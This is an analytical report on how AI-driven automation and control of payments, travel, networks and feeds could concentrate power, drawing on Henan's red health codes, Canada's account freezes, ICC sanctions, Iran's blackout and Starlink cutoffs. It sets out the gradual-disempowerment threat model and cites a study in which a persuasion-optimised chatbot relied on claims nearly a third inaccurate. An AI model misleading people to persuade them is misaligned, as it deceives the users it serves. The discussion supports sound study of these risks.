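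Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. By contrast, South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers and later became democracies. This is a tendency at most, since Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, as many countries adopting AI are now.

The process could reinforce itself, because companies that earn more from AI could spend more on influencing laws and public opinion, and the new laws could help them replace more workers. People might grow richer for a while even as they lost influence. At worst, they would later be unable to afford land or energy that AI systems used more profitably. There would be no obvious moment to switch anything off, because each handover would look sensible by itself. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete,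 plausible plan for preventing this.

### Owners, voters and resistance

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, makes the most detailed objection in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that somebody will still own the companies and the computers. All the income will go to these human owners unless AI systems earn wages of their own, which governments can tax. Presidents and chief executives will also keep their formal powers, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose them. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that a future in which AI does what it is meant to do but everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

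Defenders of the argument reply that ownership protects people only if the state enforces it. Someone who loses her savings today can still work, but in a fully automated economy she would have nothing to fall back on. People can also keep formal power after losing real control, as with the British king, in whose name the government still acts. This example is weaker than it looks, because kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, not through gradual change that nobody noticed.

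*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a new kind of company to hold AI agents' assets, gives voters the main role and expects humans to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Humans will probably keep these powers in law, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue while governments have less reason to respect the results. Robodebt's victims could vote, but they kept receiving false debts. A court case eventually brought the scheme down, though, and it didn't depend on the victims' value as workers.

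Davidson also suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* agrees that this would help a little, but points out that states and corporations pursue their own goals and would remain powerful. Even if a household's AI negotiated very well, it could still face a bank or ministry with far more money and better AI.

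Another criticism is that people will resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects protest, political movements and conflict to slow, redirect or reverse the spread of AI. This could happen before the most advanced systems arrive, because people also react to what they expect. The rule on airline pilots is a small example of such resistance. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that economic, cultural and political pressures would reinforce one another and weaken it. Jedlička shows that the outcome is open, but not that resistance would succeed.

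Davidson adds that a gradual danger leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent. But time helps only if people still have the means to act by the time they recognise the problem, and strikes are among the first means they would lose. Even if a few owners and officials stayed in charge, as he predicts, everyone else would gain almost nothing from having humans make decisions they can't influence.

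## How can control of payments, accounts and travel become power over people?

If a few owners and officials keep control of automated systems, their power over other people depends on what those people need from them. The American sociologist Richard Emerson developed this idea in 1962, and it explains fairly well what has since happened to bank customers in China, protesters in Canada and judges in The Hague.

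### Need and alternatives

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to treating power as something a person simply has, like height. A bank manager may have power over a customer and none over her own landlord, so calling her powerful means little unless one adds over whom. Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and held that it equals B's dependence on A:

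*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A)

B's dependence on A increases with how much B wants something A can provide or withhold, and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere, taking the drawbacks of the alternative into account. Emerson gave no formula for combining these two factors because he thought only observation could provide one.

Suppose the family's bank wants to worsen its terms. If switching banks would cost the parents about £100 in time and missed payments, the bank can make its terms up to £100 worse before they leave. If no other bank will take them, the only limit is how badly they need an account, and without one they can't easily receive wages, pay the rent or book the daughter's taxi. The bank now has more power over the family because they have lost their alternatives, even though the bank itself hasn't changed.

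The bank also depends on its customers, though losing one household would barely affect it. Emerson listed four ways an unequal relationship can become more equal: the weaker side wants less from the stronger side, the weaker side finds alternatives, the stronger side comes to want more from the weaker side, or the weaker side closes off the stronger side's alternatives. Workers do the last of these when they form a union, because replacing all of them is harder for an employer than replacing one.

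Automation adds two conditions to the ones Emerson identified, need and lack of alternatives. The first is the ability to target one person. A government that shuts down the internet in a whole region punishes its supporters along with its opponents, but a bank can block one woman's card without affecting other customers. The second is a low cost per person targeted. If following someone costs £1,000 a day in police wages, £1 million a day covers 1,000 people. If adding a name to a blocklist costs £1, the same money covers a million. The real cost of a blocklist is higher, because somebody has to choose the names and answer complaints, but ticket machines will then apply the decision everywhere, whatever the reason for it.

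### Why chokepoints exist

A chokepoint is a service that many people need and that one body can refuse them. Chokepoints often develop because sharing one service is easier for everyone. Connecting 11,000 banks directly to one another would take about 60 million lines (11,000 × 10,999 ÷ 2), while connecting them through one hub takes 11,000. SWIFT, a messaging network for banks, is a hub of about this size, and it becomes more useful as more banks join.

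*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), the standard account in political science, disputes the view that globalisation spreads power widely. Many networks grow so unevenly that a few points carry most of the traffic. A state can exploit such a point to watch what passes through it or to deny others access (the "chokepoint effect"). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes weaponized interdependence as a general condition in which an actor can turn its position in a network into a bargaining advantage.

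Farrell and Newman argue that to gain power from a hub on its territory, a state needs effective legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority. SWIFT is a Belgian company, and it cut off Iranian banks in 2012 when European law required it to. In 2018 it suspended some Iranian banks again after the United States restored its own sanctions, although the European Union opposed those sanctions. SWIFT was not formally subject to American law, but its directors and the banks that own it had a great deal to lose in the United States.

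Farrell and Newman wrote about states coercing other states. The same arrangement can work on individuals once the hub can recognise them by name.

### Red codes in Henan

In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan, in central China, stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Depositors began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. At the time, people in China had to show a health code, a coloured square on their phone, to enter public places or use transport. A green code let them through, while a red one marked them as infected or possibly infected and required them to quarantine. *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) reported that several depositors' codes turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main railway station in June.

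An official investigation found that 1,317 depositors were given red codes, of whom 446 had scanned in after reaching Henan and 871 were elsewhere. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, Feng Xianbin, who headed a department in the city's epidemic control centre, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, decided to assign the codes. Three others carried out the decision, including a deputy manager at the company that handled the city's data. Feng lost his posts, Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion, and the other three received demerits. The authorities defended the codes as protection against COVID-19 but offered no justification for this use of them, which the investigators called a typical abuse of power.

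The true number may be higher than 1,317. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports that one depositor said the codes of four relatives registered in her household had also turned red. Another, in Qingdao, found that even her home city's code had turned red, though she had not travelled. The investigators did not explain how officials had obtained the banks' customer lists, which let them single out depositors.

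Publicity ended the first round of red codes. The codes in the first woman's family turned green again on 14 June, the day national media covered the story widely. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that some depositors' codes turned red again in July, about two weeks after the penalties, and that many turned green as soon as their owners called the city's hotline. On 10 July a large crowd of depositors still protested outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch. Men in plain clothes beat some of them, and the next day the authorities promised to start repaying the smaller deposits. The red codes had kept some people away for a few weeks but hadn't made anyone give up their savings.

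### The list of people who ignore court judgments

The Zhengzhou officials abused a system built for another purpose, but China's list of judgment defaulters restricts travel openly and by law. The Supreme People's Court has published the list since 2013. It names people and companies that fail to obey a court judgment, usually an order to pay a debt, when the court believes they could. The stated justification is that debtors were hiding their assets and ignoring the courts, so creditors couldn't enforce their judgments.

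Chinese airlines and railways require an identity number to buy a ticket. The court passes on the defaulters' numbers, and the booking software blocks them from buying flights or seats on the fastest trains. They can still take slow trains and buses. The restrictions also cover luxury hotels, buying property and expensive private schools. A court can also restrict the spending of a debtor who isn't on the list, so the travel ban affects more people than are listed. A listing normally lasts two years, and the court should remove the name within three working days of the debtor paying.

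The *Financial Times* counted about 8.5 million people on the list in late 2023, or 0.6% of China's population, up from 5.7 million in early 2020. The court reported that new entries fell in 2024 for the first time in a decade, to about 2.46 million, while 2.82 million came off. According to the government, by mid-2019 booking systems had refused 26.8 million attempts to buy air tickets and 6 million to buy fast-train tickets, and 4.4 million defaulters had met their obligations. Some of them would presumably have paid without the list.

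China does not give each citizen a national score that rises with good deeds, falls with jaywalking and decides who may fly, though foreign descriptions often confuse this list with such a score. Its "social credit" policy is a collection of separate records and blacklists, many of them about companies. Some towns have tried giving residents points, which mostly earn small perks. The well-known Sesame Credit score belongs to a private company, Ant Group.

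The real list is narrower than the imagined score because a court must rule against someone first, and debtors know how to get off it. But people who aren't debtors can also be listed for disobeying a court, so the list is only as fair as the courts. The investigative journalist Liu Hu lost a defamation case, and the court listed him after finding his apology inadequate. He found out in 2017 when he tried to buy a plane ticket.

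### Frozen accounts in Canada

For about three weeks in early 2022, protesters against COVID-19 restrictions filled central Ottawa with trucks, and others blocked border crossings to the United States. On 14 February, Justin Trudeau's government invoked the Emergencies Act, a 1988 law that no government had used before. Under the Act, the government ordered banks and other financial firms to stop serving anyone who took part, directly or indirectly, in the prohibited gatherings, and to freeze their accounts without needing a court's approval.

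The police gave banks names, but the order also required banks to search for customers it covered. It protected banks from lawsuits if they acted in good faith, so they risked very little by freezing an account wrongly. A public inquiry later heard that banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million, an average of under C$29,000 each. The owners couldn't use their cards or make payments, and neither could spouses who shared the accounts, whatever they thought of the protest.

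Police cleared the protesters from Ottawa by 20 February, banks began releasing frozen accounts, and the government ended the emergency on 23 February. It is hard to tell how many protesters left because of the account freezes, since riot police were arriving over the same days.

The government argued that the measures were targeted, proportional, limited in time and compatible with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, according to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026). It also argued that existing laws could not deal with the blockades. Judges have so far disagreed. In January 2024, Richard Mosley of the Federal Court found the decision to invoke the Emergencies Act unreasonable, and the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026. The appeal judges also found that the system for freezing accounts and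 sharing information breached the Charter's protection against unreasonable search and seizure, according to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026).

Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the public inquiry, reached the opposite conclusion on the main question. He found in 2023 that the government had met the Act's high threshold, according to Western Standard's *Ottawa appeals Emergencies Act decision to Supreme Court of Canada*. On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal. It will also hear cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups, according to Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa's Emergencies Act appeal*.

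The emergency lasted nine days, and the first court ruling against it came 23 months later. Whatever the Supreme Court decides, a ruling can discourage the next government from doing the same thing, but the courts acted too late to help anyone who couldn't get at their rent money when it was due.

### The judges in The Hague

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people accused of genocide, war crimes and similar offences. Its 125 member states do not include the United States or Israel. In February 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order allowing sanctions against people who help the court investigate Americans or citizens of allied countries that have not accepted the court's authority. The court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, and had earlier authorised an investigation in Afghanistan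 that could have covered American personnel.

Business Standard's *US slams ICC judges with sanctions over investigation into Israel* (2025) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio says the sanctions defend American and Israeli sovereignty against a politicised court that claims "unfettered discretion" to prosecute their nationals. The court's defenders answer that the alleged crimes took place on the territory of member countries, and that foreign nationals aren't exempt from the court's jurisdiction there.

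By October 2026 the United States had sanctioned 17 persons under the order. Thirteen worked or had worked for the court, including nine of its 18 judges, and the others were a United Nations human rights expert and three Palestinian human rights groups. Their losses went well beyond property in America:

- Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her, according to La Nación's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president*. N1's *Blokirane aplikacije, zamrznuta imovina* reports that Google Maps would not load when she needed directions in London.
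- Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, had his Visa card cancelled by his bank. Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed his accounts, and bookings he made through Expedia were cancelled at once, as heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA* describes.
- Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge, told European parliamentarians that she had lost her Apple ID and iCloud storage as well as shopping and payment accounts, according to *Life under sanctions*.
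- Karim Khan, then the chief prosecutor, had his bank accounts closed. WOKV reports that Microsoft also cancelled his court email address, though Microsoft has denied suspending its services to the court.

In their complaint in *Prost v. Trump* (2026), Prost and two other judges compare the sanctions to a "financial death penalty" and say that some of those sanctioned could not get health insurance.

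### Why companies outside America complied

American companies had little choice but to comply, since breaking the order can bring up to 20 years in prison. American law doesn't generally forbid a French or Dutch bank to keep a sanctioned judge as a customer. But Visa and Mastercard are American, so a European bank can't give a sanctioned customer a card that runs on their networks. Payments in dollars normally pass through a bank in the United States, and a foreign company that sends one for a sanctioned person may cause that bank to break the law. The American government can also sanction a foreign company for giving a sanctioned person material support.

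Verfassungsblog (2025) gives the example of a European bank that isn't directly subject to the sanctions but closes an account because it fears for its American business. Suppose, using invented figures, that the bank earns €300 a year from the judge and €60 million from its business in the United States. Closing the account makes financial sense if keeping it carries more than a 1 in 200,000 chance of losing a year's American profits. No compliance department could promise that the risk was smaller, so the bank closes the account without US officials having to ask.

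Lawyers call this overcompliance, and it lets the government that benefits from it coerce people with little effort. Under Emerson's theory, the government's power would come from the bank's dependence as well as the judge's. The judge depends on the bank, which depends on access to dollars, and the United States controls that access.

European governments could change the incentive with the EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. Guillou has asked the European Commission to use it, and Belgium has also called for its use. But it might not be enough. When the EU extended the statute to American sanctions on Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more.

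On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains that licences still allow many dealings with the court. One covers salaries, rent and members' contributions until 7 April 2027, and another covers telecommunications, cloud storage and office software with no end date. The State Department may adjust the first licence according to whether member states make "meaningful progress" on American concerns. A licence that expires gives the court's members a reason to bargain every six months, which they would lack under a complete ban because the court would have nothing more to lose.

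American judges have mostly left the sanctions in place. On 23 November, Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, ruled that the president had the authority to issue the order, but he let the three ICC judges pursue a claim that Rubio had acted arbitrarily. In a separate case, he ruled that the First Amendment protects people who submit evidence to the ICC, according to JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions*.

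The sanctions have caused a great deal of hardship, but the court has not yet given in. It says it will carry on, and the sanctions have not led it to withdraw the Israeli warrants. Its supporters are trying to find it alternatives, which is the second of Emerson's remedies. Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From 'Financial Strangulation' by Trump* reports that Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights want the European Central Bank to open an account for the court. They also want publicly owned banks with little American business to serve the sanctioned officials.

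### From hundreds of people to everyone

| Case | Number affected | Who had to cooperate | What the targets could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henan | 1,317 depositors | Five people, and everyone who checked codes | Very little while the code was red |
| Defaulter list | About 8.5 million | Courts, airlines and the railway | Slow trains, buses and ordinary shops |
| Canada | About 280 accounts | Police and financial firms | Cash, and help from family and friends |
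| ICC sanctions | 13 current or former officials, then the court | Companies in many countries | Cash and some European services |

Only the defaulter list affects millions of people, and they can still travel and buy food. The harsher measures affected few people. Technology did not limit the numbers, because nearly everyone in China had a health code and nearly every Canadian adult has a bank account. The officials in Zhengzhou could probably have turned a million codes red with about the same effort as it took to turn 1,317 red.

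One reason governments show restraint is that they depend on people too. Freezing 280 accounts had no noticeable effect on Canada's economy, but freezing 10 million would have stopped wages, mortgage payments and tax receipts, and hurt the government along with its opponents. A ruler who wanted to control a whole population would therefore leave nearly all the accounts working and convince their owners that they would lose them if they disobeyed. Such a threat does the government little harm as long as people believe it and obey.

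People would also have to lack other ways to pay, travel or get help. A protester with a frozen account can borrow cash from her sister and buy groceries without anyone's approval. She would be much worse off if every shop, landlord and bus company checked the same list and the software also blocked anyone who sent her money. Parts of this already exist. American sanctions punish people who provide services to a sanctioned judge, and in Zhengzhou a depositor's relatives also got red codes. But no government described here has cut off all these alternatives at once, even for a small group.

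The threat must also fall on the right people. Suppose a government wants to cut off 40,000 protest organisers among 40 million adults, using software that recognises 90% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It would catch 36,000 organisers and nearly 400,000 other people, so about 11 in every 12 people it cut off would not be organisers. People who expect to lose their accounts whatever they do have no reason to obey. China's defaulter list avoids this problem by relying on court judgments, which already name the debtor and the debt. There is no such record of political loyalty, though AI that reads people's messages and purchases could make guesses about it more accurate. A ruler who only wanted to frighten people might also tolerate many mistakes.

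Finally, targeting more people gives more of them a reason to join forces. In spring 2022 Shanghai confined most of its 25 million residents for about two months. An app can't keep anyone indoors, so this took an enormous number of police, medical staff and neighbourhood workers. That November, protests against COVID-19 controls broke out in many Chinese cities, and the government dropped most of the controls within weeks. The protests were not the only cause, since the virus was also spreading faster than officials could contain it. But millions of other people shared the protesters' complaint, whereas the Henan depositors had no such wide support in June.

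Automation could weaken this protection if it made governments less dependent on their people, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Public payment systems such as the US Treasury's already reach tens of millions of households from one place, so the people who run them would not have to build anything new to use them to control people.

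## How can control of networks and feeds shape what people know and do?

A woman with a frozen bank account can still ring her sister to borrow money and learn from the news that other people's accounts are frozen too. Whoever controls the networks and feeds can take that help away. They can cut off communication, monitor it, or influence it by choosing what people see.

| Power | What the controller must command | What people can do in response |
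|---|---|---|
| Cutting | International gateways and mobile operators | Use satellite links, or disguise their traffic |
| Watching | Popular apps, and records that tie accounts to real names | Use encrypted apps, meet in person, pay in cash |
| Steering | The software that ranks posts or answers questions | Look for other sources, or distrust what they see |

### Iran's blackout

Protests against Iran's government began on 28 December 2025. At first the authorities slowed internet connections in particular districts, such as the area around Tehran's Grand Bazaar. On 8 January 2026, as the protests spread, the authorities disconnected the country. *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026) puts the number of people cut off at about 92 million, the whole population.

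Networks announce to one another which internet addresses they can reach, and if they stop announcing an address, nobody elsewhere can find a route to it. On the afternoon of 8 January, Iran withdrew 98.5% of its newer IPv6 addresses, according to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran’s 2026 Shutdown* (2026). Filterwatch, which monitors censorship in Iran, believes the aim was to push traffic onto older addresses, where the state's equipment can inspect it more easily. At 10.15 pm the state blocked the older addresses too, and traffic fell below 1% of normal.

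In earlier shutdowns, Iranians could usually still use the National Information Network, a domestic system that carries banking, taxi and messaging services. This time the authorities also switched off that network, text messages and landlines.

A few people stayed online. Some officials and loyalists have "white SIM cards", which give them unrestricted access, and state-aligned news agencies kept posting on Telegram and X. A channel linked to Hassan Khomeini, a grandson of the Islamic Republic's founder, came back on 13 January, the day he condemned the protests. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that access was a reward for loyalty.

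Text messages returned from 15 January, domestic apps around the 17th and Google Search on the 18th. Most networks reconnected on 27 January, but in mid-February traffic was still at 59% of its previous level. To get access, merchants at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce had to prove their identity in person and sign a pledge about their conduct.

Filterwatch (2026) reports that Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, put the cost of the blackout at about 5 trillion tomans a day, or an estimated 90 trillion over 18 days. The monitoring group NetBlocks estimated the loss at more than $37 million a day, according to University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever*. That comes to roughly $670 million over the same period, or $7 for each Iranian. Hashemi also warned that the average online business could survive only about 20 days, according to bne IntelliNews'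 *Iran's internet traffic recovers 18 days after nationwide shutdown*. The cost probably helped to bring the services back. But the authorities imposed another near-total shutdown on 28 February, within minutes of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, according to NIAC's *Iran's Two-Wave Internet Blackout*.

Iran's blackout was extreme, but shutdowns are common. Access Now's *Rising repression meets global resistance* lists 313 in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* (2026) lists only 69, in eight countries, between October 2025 and late October 2026. Access Now also counts the blocking of a single platform such as WhatsApp, which may explain much of the difference.

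### Russia's lists of permitted sites

Since 2025, Russia has often switched off mobile internet in particular regions, officially to disrupt Ukrainian drones. The reason is plausible, since a drone can use a mobile network to navigate and send back pictures. But the outages also stopped people from ordering taxis and paying in shops.

In August 2025 Russia's digital ministry and mobile operators agreed to keep chosen services running during outages. Meduza's *Russia prepares ‘white list’ of essential services to keep online* (2025) mentions shopping sites, deliveries, taxis and the connections that cash machines use. A permitted list blocks every site that isn't on it, including sites officials have never heard of, whereas an ordinary blocklist blocks only the sites it contains.

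Suppose a complete mobile internet outage costs a region £10 million a day in lost trade. If the permitted services stay online and carry £8 million of that trade, the outage costs only £2 million a day, and a government prepared to lose £20 million can maintain the outage for ten days instead of two.

The first list included government services, the Mir payment system and the state-backed messenger Max, but not WhatsApp, according to Reuters' *Russia lists local apps that will survive its internet blackouts* (2025). The digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said the ministry chose sites by popularity and that the list would include "all resources needed for life", according to Interfax's *Russia's Digital Ministry to weekly update list of sites* (2025). But tens of millions of Russians were using WhatsApp, so popularity cannot explain its absence.

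In April 2026 the ministry added a supermarket chain and a group that searches for missing people to the white list. It also added the channel of the propagandist Vladimir Solovyov, according to Meduza's *Russia adds propagandist Vladimir Solovyov’s channel to ‘white list’* (2026). By then Moscow was having outages too, and The Record's *Moscow seeks to limit internet to state-approved websites amid ongoing outages* describes how lists of permitted websites arrived there. Global Voices' *Inside-net* (2025) warned that the lists covered so many services that Russia could apply them to all internet connections, not only during mobile outages.

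### Who can switch off Starlink?

A satellite link avoids the government's gateways, but its users depend on whoever runs the satellites. Elon Musk's SpaceX began supplying Ukraine with terminals for its Starlink satellite network soon after Russia invaded in February 2022, and by April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000.

Musk said that in September 2022 he refused a request to switch on Starlink near Crimea, where it had no coverage, for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. He feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk had claimed that he ordered existing coverage cut to prevent the attack, but Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. Musk had no military contract at the time (Fortune, 2023), so he was free to refuse.

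The other incident, near Kherson, was an actual shutdown, if three people familiar with the order are right. Reuters' *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) cites them as saying that around 30 September 2022 Musk ordered an engineer to cut coverage where Ukraine was trying to retake land, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and a Ukrainian official blamed the outage for the failure to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav, although Ukraine later took the town. SpaceX calls the report inaccurate but has not said what is wrong with it. Zadorozhnyy's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* quotes Musk as saying in March 2025 that "Starlink will never turn off its terminals".

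The Pentagon began paying for Starlink in Ukraine in 2023, on terms it did not disclose, according to Reuters. It also bought Starshield, a military version of the service. A military official told SpaceNews it was fair to assume the Starshield contract would stop Musk from turning the service off on a whim. By December 2024, two contracts provided Starshield to 3,000 terminals in Ukraine, as Bloomberg's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024) reports.

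In February 2026 SpaceX's control of the network helped Ukraine. The company cut off terminals that were not registered there, which damaged Russian units' communications, according to OSW (2026). But on the night of 14 October, Starshield stopped working for anything moving faster than 160 km/h. Drones lost their connection and crashed, and Ukraine found it harder to intercept Russia's fastest attack drones. Nobody admits to making the decision, and the accounts conflict:

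- SpaceX first told Ukrainian officers that the cause was a technical error, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*. The White House also called it a malfunction, as Pitsuriak, in *Musk said that Ukraine allegedly violated the terms of use*, reports.
- Musk says that the American government controls Starshield, while American officials say that SpaceX does.
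- Reuters reported that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Korea Times' *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal; Musk says Kyiv violated terms* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Musk gave it, according to Axios' *Ukraine’s Starlink woes spur Europe to look for Musk alternatives* (2026).
- Hindustan Times cites an American government source who says that the decision bypassed the Pentagon, and that SpaceX partly restored the service only after the Pentagon sent it a notice of non-compliance.

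The two newspaper reports could both be right if Musk and someone in the White House acted together. Vice President JD Vance has hinted that they did, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine Disputes Elon Musk's Claim That Its Military Violated Starlink's Terms* (2026). Musk also accused Ukraine of using the civilian Starlink service for offensive strikes. An adviser to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy replied that the civilian service already cut out at speeds of 70 to 90 km/h, which is too slow for the drones used in such strikes.

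Full speeds returned on 24 October, but in early November the limit came back over Russian-occupied territory. *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine* (Bellini, 2026) reports that American senators were demanding to know who had ordered it. The contract may have helped the Pentagon get the service back in October, but it did not prevent the cut, and Ukraine can't enforce a contract between SpaceX and the Pentagon.

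Ukraine also cannot easily switch from Starlink to another network. The French company Eutelsat has about 600 satellites in its OneWeb network, against more than 11,000 for SpaceX, and customers have already taken all its available capacity in Ukraine, according to Defence24's *Ukraine wants a European Starlink*. OneWeb's terminals are also heavier and use more power than Starlink's, according to The Straits Times' *As Ukraine struggles with Starlink and US satellite data*. The Finnish firms ICEYE and Nokia expect to launch their first satellites for Ukraine in 2028, and the European Union plans the first launches of its own network, IRIS², for 2029. Eutelsat's chief executive says that his board would have to approve cutting off a country, so the decision would still rest with a small group, but one angry person could not make it alone.

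### One app for messages, identity and money

A messaging company can see who talks to whom, even if encryption stops it from reading the messages. If its app also checks people's identity and handles their payments, the company can combine these records. Suppose a woman whose account is linked to her identity card messages a friend, then pays for a train to the site of a protest. The company knows who she is and can infer roughly when she went and whom she was meeting. It can also suspend her account, cutting her off from her friends, her money and her proof of identity at the same time.

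Russia is building such an app. The technology company VK launched Max in 2025, and since September of that year the law has required sellers to install it on new phones. The government wants people to use it for official services, proof of identity and payments as well as messages. Critics expect it to become a surveillance tool. Russian law obliges messaging companies to give the security services access to messages, so the main worry remains even if Max asks for fewer permissions on a phone than WhatsApp or Telegram, as Russian state media say. Max is also on the permitted lists, so it keeps working during mobile outages that cut off WhatsApp.

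There is little public evidence of how the Russian state uses Max's data, but researchers have studied China's WeChat for years. More than a billion people use Tencent's app to send messages and pay for things. In 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, sent politically sensitive files between accounts registered outside China. WeChat then blocked the same files when the researchers sent them to an account registered in China, but let through similar files that were new to the platform. WeChat must therefore have been inspecting the foreign users' conversations and using them to improve its censorship in China.

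In October 2022, a man hung banners criticising Xi Jinping from a bridge in Beijing. Many people who shared pictures of the banners on WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, lost their accounts, and some published apologies and begged Tencent to restore them. People can switch to an encrypted app and carry cash, but one person who leaves WeChat gains little privacy and loses touch with everyone who stays. A group of friends could leave together, but they would find it hard to coordinate the move without using WeChat.

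### Changing minds through a feed

Steering what people see in their feeds leaves them free to talk, and they may not notice it. Ranking posts for engagement can already harm users without anyone intending it, and an operator with a political aim could adjust the same software to serve that aim.

The best recent evidence of what biasing a feed might achieve is a seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that the algorithmic feed moved users' views on the war in Ukraine in a conservative direction. People kept following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to, so an operator might need to bias a feed only for a while.

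The effect across a whole country is small, though. If a fifth of adults use X and the algorithm makes all of them 4.7 points more likely to prioritise Republican issues, the change the experiment found, the average across all adults rises by less than one point (0.2 × 4.7 = 0.94). Several platforms with the same bias could move the average further, but they would need one owner, or owners who agreed.

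Search engines may have more influence over people who have not made up their minds. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015) ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, and gave some of them search results that favoured one candidate. They concluded that such rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. But in four of the five experiments, Americans read about an Australian election, so they knew almost nothing about the candidates beforehand. Participants also gave their opinions straight after a single search.

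An operator can also change what people do without changing their opinions. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook reminded about 60 million users to vote and showed them pictures of friends who said they had done so. Robert Bond and colleagues (2012) compared users with public voting records and estimated that the message produced about 340,000 extra votes, mostly through its effect on friends. Facebook showed the message to users regardless of their politics, but a platform could help one party, without publishing anything false, by showing such a message only to that party's likely supporters.

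### Persuasion by conversation

A chatbot can answer a person's particular doubts, which a feed cannot do. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well chatbots persuade people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). Almost 77,000 participants in Britain each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes. The model that the researchers had optimised most for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. It did this mainly by making many factual claims, nearly a third of them inaccurate. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little.

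In June 2026 Hackenburg and other colleagues reported a stronger result in a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a questionnaire answer because it costs the person money.

This is still a long way from controlling a population. Participants in such studies agree to take part and give the AI their attention, while most people close unwanted political messages. People can also read the other side's case afterwards. A ruler who controlled the main messaging app and blocked its rivals would have an advantage that no experiment gives its AI. His chatbot could start conversations with everyone, and nobody could easily check its claims. It is unknown whether people would keep believing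 it after months of this.

### Do people see through it?

People may distrust media that they know the state runs. Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas (2018) studied Ukraine's 2014 elections by comparing places that could receive Russian television with similar places nearby that could not. Reception increased the overall vote for pro-Russian parties, but it mainly swayed people who already leaned towards Russia, and it may have put others off. Distrust therefore protects some people, often those who would have been hardest to persuade anyway.

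How easily people can evade control depends partly on the method. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, which fetches the blocked page for her. This works against a blocklist until censors find that computer. Under a permitted list it fails at once, unless the computer can be reached through an approved address. Some Russian services got onto the list as something else, such as an online shop, and then became VPNs. The government is now trying to stop this, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026).

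Some Iranians got around the January blackout. Most VPNs failed, but volunteers connected thousands of people by sharing Starlink terminals. They also set up servers for a messaging app that ran on the domestic network. Filterwatch says the app reached hundreds of thousands of users and perhaps millions, though nobody seems to have counted them. Even if it reached millions, most of the country's 92 million people were still cut off.

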